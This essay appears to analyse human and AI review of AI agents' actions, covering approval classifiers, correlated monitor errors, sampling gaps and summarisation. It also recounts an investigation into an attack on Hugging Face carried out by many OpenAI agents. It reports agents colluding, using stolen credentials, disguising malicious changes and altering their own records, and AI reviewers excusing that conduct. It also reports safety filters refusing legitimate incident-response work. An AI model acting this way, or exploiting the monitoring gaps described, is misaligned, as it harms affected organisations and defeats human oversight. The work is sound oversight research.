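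The difference may come from who sets the pace. The mammogram readers chose when to stop and how long to look, while checkpoint screeners have passengers waiting. Reviewing a queue of past flags is more like reading mammograms, and approving actions while an agent waits is more like screening passengers. A fixed break every 20 minutes would probably do little to improve detection for people reviewing past flags, though it may make the job more bearable.

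Screeners did slightly better away from the pressure of the checkpoint. Latscha and colleagues found that the same screeners missed 13% of seeded threats beside the conveyor belt and 1.1 percentage points fewer in a quiet remote room, a relative reduction of 8.7%. Differences between individuals mattered more than the room, the time on task or the workload, so the researchers expect selecting and training screeners well to help more than moving them.

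Rotation may have a slower benefit that these studies couldn't detect. Reid and colleagues recommend having people make some decisions themselves, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge an agent's work.

### Second reviewers

A second reviewer is most useful when the two make different mistakes. If each misses a share m of the harmful actions they open, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

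share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With each reviewer catching 70%, the result depends heavily on ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Caught by at least one reviewer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.6 | 78% |
| 1 | 70% |

Some correlation between reviewers' errors is unavoidable because some cases are harder than others. If reviewers catch 95% of obvious harm and 45% of subtle harm, and the two kinds are equally common, the correlation is about 0.3 even if the reviewers never speak to each other.

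In English breast screening, two experts read every woman's mammograms independently. If both work through a batch in the same order, they may both be tired when they reach the same cases, so a trial had the second expert read the batch in reverse. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that this made no difference in short sessions, which is unsurprising if the experts' detection wasn't declining in the first place. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, using pairs of searchers also failed to reduce the effect of rarity.

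Double review also takes up time available for audits. Ten reviewers who each read a different random set of flags catch about 0.5 harmful actions a day at 70% sensitivity. If two people read each flag, the team reads half as many flags and catches about 0.32 harmful actions a day, even if the readers' errors are independent. A second reader therefore makes sense for a short queue of serious cases that the team already reads in full. If either reader can escalate a case, false escalations will also rise.

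Two people who read the same summary are likely to repeat its mistakes. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a security test and let the test continue. A colleague given the same explanation would probably have done the same. The organisation could give the second reviewer the raw actions without the agent's explanation or the first reviewer's verdict, and have the second reviewer ask the test's owner which systems the agents had permission to reach.

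## Using AI for the first review

AI reviewers can read far more than people can. An organisation can have AI decide whether actions may run, discard false alarms before they reach the queue, or condense many trajectories into a report that people read instead. However, a second human reviewer who reads the same summary as the first will probably repeat the summary's mistakes, and AI reviewers carry the same risk.

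### An AI that approves or blocks actions

Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review use a second model instead of the user to answer permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping the job of doing the task separate from the job of reviewing actions. OpenAI optimises the working agent to finish its task, which creates pressure to treat permission rules as obstacles. The reviewing model only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

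Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive one can't sway the verdict, and the results of earlier commands. A version that read everything did worse on overreaching actions. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the job could have belonged to someone else.

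Auto-review judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. It weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage, and it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 0.9% of out-of-sandbox actions that users had approved |
| Overreach caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of artificial cases |
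| Other dangerous actions caught | 94.3% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 99.3% of artificial cases in which outside text misdirected the agent |
| When a person hears about it | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | About three times in 10,000 actions |

The tests differ too much to rank the two systems. Auto-review's 0.9% is also accurate only if users were right to approve those actions, and people who click through prompts will have approved some they shouldn't have. Its 99.3% falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI says Auto-review let some of these actions through mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

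At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, the fleet in the running example would send people about 300 questions a day instead of 72,000. Each agent would ask about once every three days. Auto-review would also deny about 400 actions a day without people hearing about them, because the agents would find other ways to continue. This saves a lot of time, but many agents attempting the same forbidden action may be the first sign of a wider problem. OpenAI tracks rejection rates, user overrides and frequently flagged commands, which could reveal such a pattern if someone checks them.

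By April 2026, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the text that OpenAI's own staff processed with the Codex desktop app. In a promotional article, Anthropic describes customers who are enthusiastic about auto mode but still handle some actions themselves. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding but personally checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, verifies each command by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These customers may not be typical, since Anthropic chose them for promotion, but most of the actions they handle themselves are hard to undo.

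Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. In the fleet, the remaining 10% would still be 7,200 requests a day. An AI reviewer therefore needs authority to refuse actions as well as approve them to reduce the load enough.

Neither system removes the need for other monitoring. Auto-review does not review actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a guarantee of security.

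### A second filter on flags

AI can also review flags after a monitor has raised them. The running example starts with 10,010 flags a day, of which about 10 mark harmful actions. Suppose a second AI removes 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones:

1. False flags left: 10,000 × 0.05 = 500.
2. True flags left: 10 × 0.9 = 9.
3. Precision: 9 / 509, or about 1.8%, compared with 0.1% before.

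At five minutes each, the remaining 509 flags take 42 hours to read. Ten reviewers have 60 hours a day, so they can read them all. They would review nine harmful actions a day instead of 0.7. If they recognised 70% of these, they would catch about six a day instead of one every two days.

These rates are realistic. Auto mode's second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's wrong blocks and kept about 89% of its correct ones. The 89% comes from only 52 cases, but the second stage kept 96% of the correct blocks on the 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

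But the filter also discards one harmful action a day that the first monitor had caught. The reviewers could use their remaining 18 hours to review roughly 210 of the 9,501 discarded flags, but they would find a harmful one only about once every 45 days.

### When both filters make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that the second filter removes 95% of the first monitor's false flags. A developer who tested the filter on ordinary harmless actions would probably overestimate that figure, because false flags are the harmless actions that the first monitor has already misclassified. If the first model mistakes moving a database for theft, a similar model may make the same mistake.

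Let k be the share of false flags that mislead both systems. If the second filter removes 95% of the others, the number left is:

false flags left = 10,000 × [k + 0.05 × (1 − k)]

The next table assumes that nine true flags remain in every case and that ten reviewers choose at random when they can't read everything.

| False flags that mislead both | False flags left | Hours to read all flags | Harmful actions opened per day |
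|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 42 | 9 |
| 10% | 1,450 | 122 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 2,875 | 240 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 5,250 | 438 | 1.2 |

An overlap of only 10% halves the number of harmful actions that reviewers open. At 50%, the second filter is barely worth having, although reviewers still do better than with no filter.

Shared misses matter more when two monitors read the same actions and either can raise a flag, as with two human reviewers. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 1% of these actions when their misses are independent, but 5.5% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

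Anthropic argues that auto mode, which ignores the agent's reasoning, complements monitors that read it. Because the two systems see different information, their errors should be less alike. An agent may describe a harmful deletion as routine tidying, or reveal a harmful aim in its reasoning while its commands still look normal. This is a good reason to combine the two, though Anthropic offers no measurement of how much their errors overlap.

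### Summaries of summaries

Some harm is invisible in any single interaction. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site, but thousands of such requests might come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described in February 2025 how Anthropic looks for such patterns when customers have Claude operate a computer. The method has three steps:

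1. A model condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and refers to specific interactions as evidence.
3. A person reads the reports with worrying ratings. If the person agrees that a report suggests a violation, they open the interactions it cites and a random sample of others.

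The method can also find harm that the instructions don't specifically mention. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the interaction was harmful. The second-level reports were harder to score because they contain broader inferences. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable but give no percentage.

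An AI summariser can average 98% and still leave out rare harmful actions. Suppose the fleet's million daily actions make up 10,000 runs, two of which contain harmful actions. If the AI summarised every harmless run perfectly but always left out the decisive step in the harmful ones, 99.98% of the summaries would still be complete. An organisation would need to test the summariser on known harmful runs to discover the problem.

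A summary can also be accurate and still mislead. "The agent freed disk space by removing old archives" could describe an agent that deleted the only backups, and the reviewer would have no reason to open the original. The random sample in Anthropic's procedure wouldn't help, because reviewers draw it only after a report has raised suspicion.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Outside researchers had to rely on AI summaries when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the limits of their method. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

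The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 trajectories, more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and seven agreed questions to answer. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the length of the trajectories to 10,000 typical novels. If a novel has 90,000 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading them all would take 60,000 hours. Three people each reading six hours a day would need about nine years with no days off. In six days, they could finish 18 novels.

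Even this figure may be too low, because the comparison implies nearly eight novels per trajectory, or roughly 900,000 tokens, and the investigators report that many trajectories were several million tokens long. Agents' logs are also harder to read than novels. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed the investigators to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough for a model to read the text of 10,000 novels in about three minutes.

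The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search all the trajectories for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of text, the model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection, then wrote reports. The investigators read those reports and checked selected claims against the originals.

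Reading the reports became a bottleneck too. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators had little time to read or use the results.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of trajectories. An early search for deception missed that some agents had altered parts of their own records. A later search for these alterations found at least 96 affected trajectories but missed others that the investigators knew about.

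The analysis agents also described some conduct too charitably. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". "The board" was the other agents on the message board, most of which later joined the attack.

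This is a single example, but the second AI reviewer made the error worse. The two reviewers may have been prone to the same error because they used the same model, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that the analysis agents lied, but doubted they would have noticed if the agents had. The investigation used OpenAI's models throughout, so it can't show whether another company's model would have judged the conduct more strictly.

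### How the investigators checked the AI's work

The most useful check was for missing data. On the second visit, the investigators had 285 trajectories. They took a random sample of messages from the board and had an AI search the trajectories for the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI later repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the trajectories contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

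OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. This time the AI traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the responsible agent for six more. People could verify these matches. Judgements about an agent's motives are much harder to check, so the findings about which agents took part are more reliable than those about their motives.

In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Greenblatt found that the AI analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and reports that the team learned of central parts of the story only on the last visit. Each analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the material, so no human or AI had read all of it.

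Wijk and colleagues believe a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors. They also say an investigation of this kind would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Realistically, they would have had to leave nearly all the trajectories unread.

### AI triage in security operations centres

There is little independent evidence on whether AI triage helps working SOCs catch more attacks. Most SOCs still compile their performance figures largely by hand, so few could easily compare results before and after adopting AI triage. The automatic blocking system at the research centre NCSA relieved analysts of nearly half their alerts, but it acted on preset patterns, so its results don't show how well an AI would judge alerts.

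According to Willison, Hugging Face's responders to the July attack first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell an incident responder from an attacker. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, which helped them work out what had happened.

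The outside investigators at OpenAI had the same problem until the company gave them access without those filters. An AI reviewer that works well on ordinary alerts may therefore refuse to read the most serious ones. A SOC can test for this beforehand by running the logs of an old attack through the model it plans to use, and keep a self-hosted model as a backup.

The responders were investigating a known attack. This is easier in one respect than triage, which requires noticing a few real attacks among thousands of harmless alerts.

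### Attention, coverage and cost

AI reviewers don't get tired, but they may repeat the same error. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands while human testers refused 13.6%, and only the testers did worse late in their sessions. However, a classifier that wrongly treats "clean up" as permission to overwrite a project's history may do so every time, whereas a tired person who misses such a command might recognise a similar one the next day.

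AI can also read everything in principle, but companies check only a sample of some traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists one monitor that checks all the output from common agent tools but doesn't see the prompts. Another sees both, but checks only 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents. If one of these actions can be recognized as harmful only alongside the prompt, there is a 75% chance that the second monitor never checks it. If an incident includes five such actions and each is sampled independently, there is a 76% chance that the monitor checks at least one.

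Anthropic monitored tests of new models less thoroughly. In August 2026, it acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the test records, and only after the tests. Its models had broken into real systems during such tests. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

Cost is a plausible reason for sampling instead of reading everything. AI review is cheap compared with human reading, but OpenAI's monitoring still uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The Hugging Face investigation cost about $300 per trajectory. At that price, reviewing the fleet's 10,000 daily runs would cost $3 million a day. The real figure would be far lower because those runs would be much shorter and need fewer searches, but an organisation still can't give every run the scrutiny it gives a major incident.

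### Checking the AI reviewer

Adding a person after the AI doesn't necessarily add an independent judgement. The investigators at OpenAI were experts with a strong interest in finding errors, and they still had to defer substantially to the analysis agents. A reviewer who has to check 500 AI-written verdicts in a day is likely to defer more. If reviewers always accept the AI's verdict, adding more of them won't catch any errors the AI missed.

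Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's. This works for a short command, but without help, no reviewer can form a view of a trajectory as long as several novels. For long trajectories, the AI can instead cite the exact actions behind each claim so that a person can check the evidence. A reviewer who checks only the cited actions will still miss whatever the AI left out.

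People who have an AI read documents to answer their questions also miss the new questions they would have thought of while reading, as the writer Robin Sloan points out in *digital pantograph*. The search for altered records supports this concern, because the investigators thought of it only after following up the results of an earlier search. The best remedy is for people to keep reading some material that no AI has selected or summarised. In the running example, the second filter leaves the ten reviewers with 18 spare hours a day between them, and they could spend a few of those hours reading randomly chosen runs from start to finish.

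Independence also depends on who controls the material. OpenAI supplied the investigators' data, models and computing budget, and it could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. OpenAI also provided the larger set because they asked for broader data, so the arrangement allowed real scrutiny. But an organisation that uses a company's model to review that company's agents should at least have a different model check a sample of the verdicts.

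An organisation can test the whole process by inserting seeded cases before the first monitor instead of in the human queue. If the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions, the filter keeps 90% of the true flags and reviewers recognise 70% of those that reach them, reviewers should escalate about 62% of the seeded cases. Recording where each missed case dropped out shows whether to fix the monitor, the filter or the human review.
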